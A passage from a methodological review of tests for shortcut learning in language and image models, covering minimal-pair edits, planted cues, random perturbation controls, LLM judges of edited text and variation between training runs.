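The single 5% baseline is also probably too high for some models and too low for others, since overall flip rates ranged from 1.1% for GLM-5 to 7.7% for Qwen3-32B. The baseline was not matched to the size of the edits either. Replacing an analyst with a blog changes more words than replacing a name, which could explain some of the difference between authority and demographic edits.

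The rates in finance are well above the baseline, although each model was tested on only ten cases per kind of edit in each area. It is less clear that they reveal a shortcut, since a careful investor might also give more weight to a professional analyst than to an anonymous blog. Sensitivity to framing is harder to justify, provided that the two wordings state the same fact.

### A threshold that the test cannot reach

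ICE-GUARD also includes a randomisation test that would have matched the size of the edits. For each case, it calls for 20 random word substitutions of the same length as the targeted edit and in the same part of the text. It then calculates a "win rate":

win rate = (1/N) Σ 1[dᵢ > (cᵢ₁ + … + cᵢ₂₀)/20]

Here N is the number of cases, dᵢ is 1 if the targeted edit flips the answer to case i and 0 otherwise, and the c values record the same for the 20 random edits. The bracket is 1 when the inequality is true. Basu and Chakraborty treat a win rate above 55% as confirming that the targeted edit has a systematic effect.

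As written, no targeted edit could pass this test at the flip rates Basu and Chakraborty report. The average of the c values is never negative, so a case with dᵢ = 0 can never count as a win. Only flipped cases can, so the win rate cannot exceed the flip rate. To pass 55%, a targeted edit would have to flip more than 55% of the answers, but the highest flip rate for any area and kind of edit was 22.6%. They report no win rates, so their conclusions depend on the 5% baseline.

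Comparing totals would solve the problem. Suppose targeted edits flip 22 of 100 answers, and each of the 20 rounds of random edits flips between 3 and 8. The targeted edits flip more answers in every round, so their win rate is 100%. Under the published formula, the win rate would be at most 22%.

The parent framework does count wins draw by draw. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) uses it to test explanations that mark the words a model supposedly relied on. The test keeps only the marked words and measures how much of the original prediction remains, then repeats this with 50 random sets of words of the same size. In the paper's example, the explanation for a positive film review marks "gorgeous" and "seductive". Keeping these words preserves more of the prediction than 46 of the 50 random sets do, a win rate of 92%.

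Without this control, a raw score can mislead. Deleting most of a text damages almost any prediction, so an explanation can appear to identify important words when random words would do as well. In 18 of the 56 English tests with deletion, the marked words did worse than random ones.

Even with a random control of equal size, the result can depend on how one edits the text as well as on which words one edits. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the unmarked words with words from other texts instead of deleting them, the win rate fell from 92% to 68% in the film example, and from 86% to 43% for Llama 3.2 on inference items from a version of SNLI.

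### Edits that break the solution method

The controls so far have been edits that should not change the correct answer. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of edit that both change it. They used 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems for American high-school students. Twelve doctoral students made one "simple" and one "hard" edit to each problem, changing as little text as possible. The original solution method still works after a simple edit but not after a hard one.

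The comparison tests whether a model recognises a type of problem and applies the usual method without checking that it fits. A model that does this should succeed on the simple edits but fail on the hard ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of the 18 models, all from early 2025 or before.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
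| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Both edits start from the same problem, stay close to its wording and change the answer, so unfamiliar wording or a memorised answer cannot easily explain the gap between them. But the instructions for the hard edits called for problems that need more advanced skills, so even a model with no shortcut would do worse on those.

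Huang and colleagues therefore examined individual mistakes. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three also give presentations in a certain order, and the first and third presenters must each sit next to the second. Only two of the six possible orders put the second presenter in the middle seat, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, and in about a third of those it reduced the hard version to the original problem and answered 1/12.

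In a sample of 20 errors per model, they attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to misusing a remembered method or assumption. If the 40% holds for all of o1-mini's errors on problems whose easier version it could solve, such mistakes explain around half of its drop, but this is a rough estimate because it rests on only 20 errors.

In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the difficulty constant by giving the models the same hard problems again, this time with the original problem and its solution as an example. The example helped with some problems but caused the models to fail others they had previously solved, and for most models the net gain was less than 5 points. This suggests that showing a model the old method can lead it to misapply that method. An unrelated example would have been a useful control, since any change to a prompt changes some answers.

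Simple edits can also reveal a problem. MetaMath 13B scored 32.3% on original problems from MATH's public training set, but 7.3% after simple edits. On problems from the test set, it scored 5.2% before the edits and 7.8% after. The edits lowered its score only on problems it could have seen in training, which is strong evidence of memorisation.

### An early comparison with typos

In 2018, Naik and colleagues compared random noise with targeted constructions on six natural language inference models. Besides the typos and the added "and false is not true" described earlier, they tested adding an affirmative phrase, "and true is true", once to the hypothesis or five times to the premise. The table gives the average accuracy of the six models. Chance accuracy is 33%.

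| Test | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original MultiNLI items | 70.5% |
| Typo in one word | 61.6% |
| "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 53.3% |
| "and true is true" added five times to the premise | 52.8% |
| "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 47.2% |
| Questions about numbers | 28.7% |
| Antonyms | 16.2% |

The negation test lowers accuracy by 23 points and the affirmative phrase lowers it by 17, so the negation itself accounts for about 6 points. The affirmative phrase is a better control than typos because it is nearly as long as the negation and equally odd. Typos lower accuracy by only 9 points, so using them as the only control would make the model seem to have a strong negation shortcut.

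The errors do not fit the shortcut either. A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often, but Naik and colleagues found no such increase. The models more often answered "neutral" by mistake, probably because the added words reduced the overlap between the two sentences. This test is therefore poor evidence that the models used negation as a cue on ordinary items, though they might have, as the earlier error analysis suggested.

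The typo test differed in size from the others, and its results depended partly on how each model represents words. A model that also takes individual letters as input lost about 5 points, while one that relies on stored representations of whole words lost 23. A large drop on this test may just mean that the model did not recognise the misspelt word.

The number and antonym tests used new sentence pairs, so their scores are not directly comparable with accuracy on the original items. The antonym test is still informative. It pairs sentences such as "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story", and the intended answer is always "contradiction". The models scored 16%, but if the items had merely been too hard, they should have scored about a third by guessing. About 86% of the errors were "entailment", the answer that a model relying on word overlap would give.

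## Detection rates when the shortcut is known

A test's detection rate is the share of a model's shortcuts that the test finds. For an ordinary model, this rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many shortcuts the model uses. Experimenters can get around this by planting a cue in the training data, so that they know at least one shortcut the model could have learned.

A model may not learn a shortcut planted in its training data. Suppose experimenters plant a cue in 100 training sets and train a model on each. Eighty models come to rely on the cue, and 20 ignore it. If a test flags the shortcut in 60 of the 80 and in 2 of the 20, its detection rate is 75% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Dividing the 60 correct detections by all 100 models would understate the detection rate as 60%, because it would count the 20 models that ignore the cue as if they relied on it.

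*Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) tests a method that examines how strongly a model's output responds to tiny changes in the input. The method found 79% of the planted shortcuts, with no false alarms on clean datasets. This figure is close to a detection rate, but it is calculated over datasets, so a model that never learned the planted shortcut would count as a miss. In datasets with a planted shortcut, the method correctly identified only 83% of the unaffected classes as unaffected.

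### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted cues in film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They copied some of the training examples, inserted made-up words that occur nowhere else, and set the label according to those words, whatever the text said. These copies made each training set 20% larger. The cues were of three types:

- A single word determines the label.
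- A word determines the label only if a second word is also present.
- The order of two words determines the label.

The models were checked for use of the cues on test sets in which only the planted words predict the label. Models trained with the cue scored at least 99.7%, and models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. On ordinary test items, the planted cue lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a standard test would hardly have shown a difference.

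They used these models to evaluate methods that rank the words in an input by their importance to the model. One method, LIME, is a form of random perturbation. It masks many random subsets of the words and fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which words were masked. The table shows the percentage of planted words that LIME ranked at the top for BERT, with 100 and 3,000 maskings per input. For two-word cues, the top means the first two places.

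| Planted cue | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 89 / 98 | 91 / 99 | 67 / 100 |
| Word that needs a second word | 80 / 88 | 62 / 77 | 54 / 59 |
| Ordered pair | 71 / 77 | 44 / 71 | 51 / 78 |

Random perturbation can therefore find a cue that nobody suspected, if the tester records which words each edit changed. It avoids much of the dilution described earlier because each edit masks many words.

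These percentages are not detection rates, however. Every input contained the cue, and a real tester may not have such inputs. LIME also ranks some word first even if the model has no shortcut, so a high-ranking word is only a possible shortcut.

Minimal pairs can also miss the two-word cues. If a tester suspects one of the words and adds it to a clean review, the model's answer should not change, because the shortcut requires both words. Removing the word from a review that contains both would expose the shortcut.

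All the planted cues were perfectly reliable in the added examples, and the models almost always followed them. The results therefore provide little evidence about weak shortcuts, which a model follows only some of the time.

### Planted marks in images

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class of images. To measure a model's reliance on a cue, they took clean images that the model did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how often the model switched to that class. They labelled a model as relying on the cue if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

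They then tested whether explanation methods could distinguish the two kinds of model. Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence the answer, usually highlighted the tag in models that relied on it. But they also tended to highlight it in normal models, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on it. None of the heat-map methods worked reliably for the blurred background.

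The methods did worse when the user did not know what to look for and saw explanations only for clean images. In one study, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a model with a shortcut was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. It fell to 2 only when participants had been warned about possible cues and saw scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, including the cue.

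A newer method, which traces a prediction back to regions of particular training images, may help detect unknown cues. Bacha and George (2025) report in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* that it reveals planted patches that conventional heat maps miss.

Adebayo and colleagues left out all models with scores between 10% and 85%, the range where weak shortcuts would fall. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes a model that would probably fall in this range. Its training data linked a small marker to pictures of cars. Adding the marker to 9,000 test images of other things changed 33.5% of the model's predictions, compared with 1.2% for a model trained without the link. By the sample-size formula given earlier, about 18 images per group would be enough to detect this difference. A shortcut can therefore be too weak to meet Adebayo and colleagues' definition but still be easy to detect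 with a targeted edit.

Both image studies use the targeted edit to establish that the model relies on the cue. They cannot measure how often that edit detects a shortcut, because they count a shortcut as real only if the edit reveals it. They also do not show how often a tester would think of the right cue.

### Weaker links between cue and label

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, instead varied how strongly the cue was linked to the label. They used naturally occurring cues, such as pacemakers in chest X-rays, and selected training images so that 50%, 75% or 100% of those with the target label contained the cue. At 50%, the cue carried no information about the label. An image generator then added the cue to test images that lacked it and removed it from those that had it.

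The table shows how many percentage points the model's probability for the target label moved. Each cell gives the results for training at 50%, 75% and 100%. The first column of results ignores the direction of the change.

| Images and cue | Average size of change | Fall when cue removed | Rise when cue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, pacemaker | 12 / 15 / 36 | −1 / 14 / 40 | 2 / 3 / 26 |
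| Chest X-rays, chest drain | 3 / 7 / 13 | −1 / 1 / 4 | 2 / 10 / 22 |
| Skin lesions, ruler marks | 9 / 10 / 19 | −4 / 1 / 15 | 3 / 9 / 20 |
| Faces, smile | 14 / 17 / 32 | 9 / 18 / 36 | −4 / 4 / 27 |

The models trained at 50% provide a baseline for how much the edit alone changes the answers, much as paraphrases would. For the models trained at 75%, the average change is only 1 to 4 points above that baseline, so a test based on the average change could easily miss the shortcut.

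The signed changes, in which opposite disturbances cancel out, are more sensitive. Removing a pacemaker lowered the probability by 14 points at 75% but not at all at 50%. Adding one changed it by only 3 points at 75% and 2 points at 50%. For chest drains, adding the cue revealed more than removing it. A tester who edits in only one direction may therefore miss a weak shortcut that the opposite edit would show.

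Weng and colleagues set no threshold for reporting a shortcut, so their results do not give a detection rate. They look for changes that grow with the strength of the link, which requires several models trained on different data, but someone testing a finished model has only one. The generator can also alter other parts of the image, including signs of the disease, which would add to the apparent effect of the cue.

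A null result may also be correct when the link between cue and label is weak. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tested methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts. On altered images of handwritten digits, the methods brought no substantial improvement until the link exceeded 85%. The models may have hardly used the weaker cues, although the methods may also have failed to remove them.

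### How UNMASK finds and tests cues

*UNMASK*, which the section on contrast sets mentioned for its HANS results, looks for shortcuts that nobody planted. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads batches from a sample of 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list of negations. The 625 proposals shrank to 172 after the removal of duplicates and faulty code.
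2. A statistical test checks whether each pattern is linked to a label, with a correction for the number of tests, and a second test repeats the check on separate examples. From the patterns that pass, the program selects the ten with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.
3. A further check uses examples that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one linked to it. If the model chooses the linked label unusually often on these examples, GPT-4o edits examples with the pattern to remove it while keeping the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model labels the edited example without seeing the intended answer.
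4. The program compares the model's probability for the linked label before and after each edit:

Δp = p(label | edited example) − p(label | original example)

UNMASK confirms a cue if the average Δp is below −3 percentage points and a paired test gives a p-value below 0.01. It confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same cues confirmed in all three training runs. The table shows five of the cues.

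| Cue (linked label) | Edited examples | Average Δp, points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words (entailment) | 106 | −15.0 | confirmed | confirmed |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise (neutral) | 93 | −11.1 | confirmed | confirmed |
| Negation word in hypothesis (contradiction) | 421 | −7.9 | confirmed | confirmed |
| "and", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis (contradiction) | 75 | −6.7 | confirmed | not confirmed |
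| "always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis (contradiction) | 27 | −7.4 | not confirmed | not confirmed |

The last cue had the strongest statistical link to its label of all ten. Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as evidence that a strong link in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. The principle is right, but this cue is a poor example because its average shift was larger than that of a cue UNMASK confirmed, and it failed largely because only 27 edited examples were available. Ravuru and Srivastava give a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size, which corresponds to a 5% significance level. At the 1% level UNMASK uses, the chance is only about 15%, and raising it to 80% would take about 120 examples.

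### No control edits

UNMASK compares each shift with zero, not with the shift after a harmless edit of the same size. The average shift from harmless edits may not be zero, because the correct answer in each example is the linked label. A good model already gives that label a high probability in most cases, so an edit can lower the probability much more easily than raise it. If a model starts at 99% on every example and a paraphrase reduces one in ten to 1%, the average falls by 9.8 points, which is more than the shift for negation words.

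The sentiment results suggest that edits made by the same procedure do not always lower the probability much. UNMASK tested five cue words in one set of film reviews and eight in another, including "excellent" and "stupid". It confirmed none of them, and the average shifts were below 1 point. However, sentiment may be easier to judge after rewording than the relation between two sentences. Matched paraphrases of the MultiNLI examples would settle the question.

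The nine confirmed cues also represent fewer than nine separate shortcuts. Three are versions of word overlap, five involve negations or absolute words such as "never", and one is length. When several cues occur in the same example, the edit usually removes them together, and the whole shift is counted for each cue. A single edit to an example about temples in Nepal removed four cues. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured shift is an upper limit on each cue's own effect.

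The same edit also shows how a real shortcut could be underestimated. It replaced "no one knows" with "unknown" and added "cannot", a negation missing from UNMASK's list. The code therefore recorded the negation as removed, although a model that relies on negation could still use "cannot".

### Confirmation rates and detection rates

Nine out of ten is a confirmation rate, the share of proposed cues that pass the test. A detection rate would divide by the number of shortcuts the model uses, including those that nobody proposed:

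confirmation rate = cues confirmed / cues tested

detection rate = real shortcuts confirmed / shortcuts the model uses

Assuming all nine confirmed cues are real and distinct, the detection rate would be 30% if BERT used 30 shortcuts and 100% if it used only those nine. The confirmation rate is 90% in both cases.

UNMASK probably missed a shortcut in the IMDb film reviews. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT models trained on these reviews largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". None of the ten cues that UNMASK selected for IMDb is a rating. If its BERT model had also learned this shortcut, UNMASK missed it, and the result would still be zero out of eight. Ravuru and Srivastava regard zero as the correct result because the task is about sentiment words. That justifies not calling those words shortcuts, but it does not show that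 the model had no shortcuts.

A cue can also pass the test without being a shortcut. For models that detect toxic comments, UNMASK confirmed all ten proposed cues when it removed co-occurring cues together. The largest shift, about 66 points, was for insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic.

Repeating the search with a different language model partly checks for cues the first one missed. With an open model in place of GPT-4o, eight of the top ten cues were much the same, so the proposals are fairly repeatable, but both models may miss the same cues. UNMASK also can propose only shortcuts that a line of code can express, which excludes, for example, those based on topic or style.

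### Finding bugs with and without a list

People also find more faults when they have a list of abilities to test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method that gives testers such a list, with entries such as handling negation, word order or time, and templates for generating many test items. In a user study, 18 people with experience in language processing spent two hours testing a model that judges whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Six worked unaided, six received the list, and six received the list and the templates. The table gives averages per person.

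| | Unaided | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Items per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs of at least moderate severity | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list. The templates multiplied the number of items per test by about 40 but raised the number of bugs found by less than one per person. Still, several participants tested the right ability, such as negation, with too few varied items to expose the bug.

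These are counts rather than detection rates, since nobody knows how many bugs the model had. The participants rated the severity of their own findings, although a new rater who had written no tests gave nearly identical overall results. Many of the bugs may have been missing abilities rather than shortcuts. The participants also wrote new items with known answers instead of editing existing ones. Still, the study suggests that testers who rely only on their own ideas miss many bugs.

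### A direct comparison on planted shortcuts

No published study appears to have run both minimal pairs and random perturbation on the same planted shortcuts. The closest evidence is the LIME experiment, which had no targeted test for comparison. Yang and colleagues simulated effects of known size but did not train models to have them.

A direct comparison would need perhaps 100 models with planted cues and 100 without. The cues should include single words, pairs of words and features spread over the whole text, such as word overlap. Their link to the label should range from weak to perfect. The experimenters would measure each model's reliance on its cue with a large set of edits that the testers never see. They would keep the models with intermediate scores, which would show how strong a shortcut has to be before each test finds it.

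Two teams would then test all 200 models without knowing which ones have a planted cue. One team would list the cues it suspects and write targeted edits, with size-matched paraphrases as controls. The other would apply random edits and record every changed word. Both would use the same number of model answers and set their thresholds to flag 5% of the clean models. If a test detected half of the shortcuts, 100 models would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 10 percentage points.

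The result would depend heavily on how often the first team's list contains the true cue. In the earlier illustration, random edits had an 80% chance of success with 76,600 items per group. With that many items, a targeted edit of the right cue would almost never fail, so the targeted test would do better than random edits if the list contained the true cue more than about 80% of the time. With 1,000 items per group, even a poor list would do better than random edits.

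Experimenters could measure the quality of the lists separately with little effort. They would give people or language models samples of training data with a planted cue, ask each for a list of suspected cues, and count how many lists include the planted one.

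## Errors in the paired tests themselves

A paired test can give a wrong result even when the tester suspects the right cue. The model might never produce either sentence in real use, the edit may change more than it should, or a failure may have more than one explanation. Several studies have checked paired tests for these faults, most of which have a practical remedy.

### Ranking sentences that a model would never write

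Some paired tests, such as the grammar tests described earlier, compare the probabilities a model assigns to two ready-made sentences. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, examined whether such comparisons predict what a translation system produces when it generates freely.

They tested English–German systems for two faults that are very rare in machine translation. One is replacing a noun with the vague word *Ding* ("thing"). The other is using the genitive after prepositions such as *seit* ("since"), which require the dative. People sometimes make this mistake when they are trying to sound correct. For each fault, Vamvas and Sennrich took human translations and made a wrong version of each. A system passes a pair if it gives the correct version the higher score, which is the average log-probability per token:

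score(Y | X) = (1/|Y|) Σ log p(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here X is the English sentence, Y is the German one, yᵢ is its i-th token and |Y| is its length. For comparison, they also tested two errors that translation systems actually make, leaving out the negative prefix *un-* or a whole clause. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each system passed. The small system learned from the large one's translations.

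| Fault | Large system, human text | Large system, machine text | Small system, human text | Small system, machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ding* for a noun | 99.1 | 99.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| Wrong genitive | 95.4 | 99.9 | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| Missing *un-* | 94.0 | 96.7 | 78.3 | 93.9 |
| Missing clause | 75.5 | 87.7 | 71.3 | 86.3 |

With human text, the small system failed 9% of the genitive pairs, although such genitives hardly ever occur in real machine translations. One of the *Ding* pairs shows how this can happen. The English sentence is "Yesterday evening, the committee wanted to vote on the appointment." The small system's own translation scores −0.09, a typical probability of 91% per token. The human translator chose less common words for "committee" and "appointment", and that version scores −3.61 (about 3% per token). The version with *Ding* scores −2.34 (about 10%). The system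 fails the pair because it scores the *Ding* version above the human translation, although it would write neither.

The remedy is to build the pairs from machine-generated text. Vamvas and Sennrich had commercial systems translate the English sentences, then introduced errors into copies of those translations. The false alarms almost disappeared, but the small system still failed 14% of the pairs with a missing clause, an error that translation systems do make.

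This remedy shrinks the test because machine translations often avoid the difficult construction. The genitive test fell from 3,404 pairs to 635. Vamvas and Sennrich accept this loss when the aim is to predict what a system will write, but they recommend human-written pairs for testing how well the system handles unusual text.

In natural language inference, the model gives the same kind of answer in the test as in ordinary use, so this gap does not arise. But any paired test can still benefit from a control that checks for a fault the model is unlikely to have. If the test shows a fault that the model does not have, its other findings are also suspect.

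### How well model judges catch failed edits

A pair also gives misleading results if the edit fails to change what it should, or changes something else. Many researchers now use language models to check their edits. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) measured how well this works on restaurant reviews that crowd workers had edited to change the opinion of the food or the service. Five other workers had labelled each review, and their majority label showed which edits had failed.

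Two language models judged 529 pairs without being told which text was the edited one or what was supposed to change. An edit passed only if both judges accepted it. Klein's percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| | Successful edits | Failed edits |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 440 | 89 |
| Accepted by both judges | 220 | 14 |

The judges rejected 84% of the failed edits but also half of the successful ones. Of the pairs they accepted, 94% were correct, compared with 83% before the check.

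Klein deliberately included every failed edit in the data, so the 17% share of failed edits is higher than the true failure rate. The share of accepted pairs that are correct, 94%, also depends on how many edits failed. With the same judges, it would be about 98% if 5% of all edits failed, but only 82% if 40% failed. A tester therefore needs people to check a random sample of the edits before the judges filter them.

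Klein also planted known errors in edits that both judges had accepted. The table shows the percentage of these altered edits that the judges still accepted. The edits are to product reviews, and they add or remove a negation without changing the opinion. Each row covers 50 edits.

| Planted error | Qwen3.8-27B | gpt-oss-120b | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 98 | 86 |
| Opinion reversed | 8 | 14 | 6 |
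| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 18 | 68 | 16 |
| Text garbled | 12 | 32 | 10 |
| Minor fact changed | 76 | 88 | 70 |

A tester who used only gpt-oss-120b would miss most changes in the strength of an opinion. Klein's rules allow minor changes of meaning, which explains the last row. Allowing them is reasonable for judging sentiment but risky in natural language inference, where one changed fact can change the label.

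Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, read a sample of the accepted edits and rated 12 to 22% of the negation edits as wrong. Most of the errors were in edits that added a negation, because these tend to replace a word with a weaker negated opposite, such as "not ordinary" for "one-of-a-kind". A sound model's answers should shift after such an edit, so the shift is not evidence of a shortcut.

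It helps to report results with and without the filter. Klein's main experiments tested classifiers that read an opinion from a language model's internal representations. On the restaurant reviews, edits to the opinion of the food moved the "service" scores of the most accurate classifiers by 41 to 115% of the gap between good and bad service. With only the accepted edits, the range was 26 to 89%. The classifiers' ranking changed little, so the filter mattered more for the size of the effect than for comparisons between classifiers.

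### Rewriting twice

Some side effects occur in nearly every edit. A language model that rewrites a text usually also corrects its typos, so the original and the rewrite differ in spelling as well as in the chosen feature. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting the text twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back. It then compares the two rewrites with each other, not with the original.

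They applied the method to reward models, which score the quality of a text and which developers use to train language models. Let R(x) be the score of a text x that has the feature. Let x₀ be the rewrite without the feature and x₀₁ the second rewrite, which restores it. The two estimates of the feature's effect are:

one rewrite: R(x) − R(x₀)

two rewrites: R(x₀₁) − R(x₀)

To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to reviews that started with one. A review beginning "It wsa great to see" scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite began with "Great" and its second with "It was great", and both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimate that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives an estimate of zero.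 Over the whole dataset, the first estimate became more biased as they added typos, and the second stayed close to zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the side effects of a rewrite do not depend on whether it adds or removes the feature, and if those side effects change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present.

Negation edits may well violate the first assumption. Klein's results suggest that removing a negation can sharpen an opinion ("not good" becomes "bad"), while adding one often weakens it. The two rewrites would then differ in strength as well as in negation, so the error would not cancel. The second assumption fits flip rates poorly, because whether a side effect flips an answer depends on how close the model already was to changing it. The method is better suited to log-odds.

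### A gap in the data or a weakness of the model

A model may fail a valid test because its training data lacked such items or because it cannot learn to handle them. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, try to separate these explanations by training the failing model on a few of the test's items, then testing it on the remaining items and on the original test set. The table shows their results for two models on five of Naik and colleagues' tests.

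| Test | Score on the test | Score on the original items | Interpretation by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, word overlap | rises almost to the original level | unchanged | gap in the training data |
| Spelling errors, long premises | hardly changes | unchanged | weakness of the model |
| Questions about numbers | rises to the original level | falls | the test conflicts with the original data or has cues of its own |

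For negation and word overlap, one of the models needed only 100 examples to close more than 90% of the gap. It also needed only 100 for the questions about numbers, but it is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from them. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules are enough to answer more than 80% of those questions correctly. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of these are labelled "neutral".

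The negation result is open to a similar doubt, because every item in that test ends with "and false is not true". The model could have learned to ignore this phrase while still treating "not" as a sign of contradiction elsewhere. Closing the gap therefore shows only that the model can learn to pass the test.

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to compare numbers, for example to recognise that a marriage that lasted more than 7 years lasted more than 2. With 10,000 varied examples, it seemed to have learned the skill. But when they trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. It did much better on new items from the range it was trained on. Rozen and colleagues suggest that it mostly memorised pairs of numbers.

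The same caution applies to a result in *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (Petrov, 2025), which tested the model ELECTRA-small on 14,363 automatically generated edits of SNLI items. Training on a fifth of the edits raised the model's accuracy on the rest from 74.9% to 90.7%, and its accuracy on SNLI hardly changed (89.8% before and 89.3% after). Petrov concludes that the model had relied on superficial patterns and that the training made it more robust.

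The same program produced the training and test items, so the model could have learned that program's patterns, including its labelling mistakes. In one premise, some people are hiking on a rocky mountain trail, and in the edited hypothesis they are on a "forest trail". The label is "contradiction", although a mountain trail can run through a forest. A model that learns such labels will score higher on the test without understanding the sentences any better.

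Petrov also hand-sorted 20 errors from before the training and 20 from after it. The share attributed to negation fell from 20% to 10%, but that is a drop from four errors to two. A better test would use edits from another source, with constructions absent from the training items.

Experiments with planted shortcuts show that training on counterexamples can leave part of a shortcut in place. In *Stable but Wrong*, the image classifier that linked a marker with cars was trained further on data that included correctly labelled pictures of other things with the marker. Before this training, adding the marker to test images changed a third of the predictions. Afterwards it changed about 10%, still far more than for a model that had never learned the link.

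A classifier trained on synthetic images may also get used to the program that generated them. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) studies classifiers that use the direction from which an X-ray was taken as a cue for fluid around the lungs. It adds edited X-rays to the training data but uses an independent generator for the test, so a lower flip rate can't be due only to familiarity with the first generator's images.

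### Variation between training runs

Two models with the same design and training data can get very different results on the same test. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the examples. They tested every model on HANS, the test for three word-overlap rules. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

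| Test items | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, non-entailed overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Subject and object swapped (part of the row above) | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| HANS, non-entailed subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, non-entailed constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |

The BERT model in the original HANS study scored 0% on the swapped items, the bottom of the range across runs. The main finding still holds, because every run scored at least 93% on the entailed overlap items and none scored above 55% on the non-entailed ones. But a single run gives a poor estimate of how strongly BERT usually relies on the overlap rule.

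Variation between training runs makes comparisons between training methods especially unreliable. Scores on the non-entailed overlap items have a standard deviation of 12 points across runs. If two methods are equally good and a researcher trains one model with each, the scores will differ by 20 points or more about a quarter of the time. With ten runs per method, the standard error of the difference falls to about 5 points.

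*UNMASK* reports averages over three runs. On these items, ordinary training averaged 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Two methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts averaged 54.3% and 55.5%, with standard deviations of about 19 points. The improvement over ordinary training is probably real, but the runs do not show which of the two methods is better.

The variation between McCoy and colleagues' runs seems to reflect real differences in what the models learned. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts later work that found the 100 models form two groups, one that makes some use of grammar and one that largely ignores word order.

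McCoy and colleagues started every run from the same pre-trained BERT, but *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that results on such tests also depend on the random seed used in pre-training. McCoy and colleagues went through the training data three times, and *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that training beyond ten passes significantly improves HANS scores.

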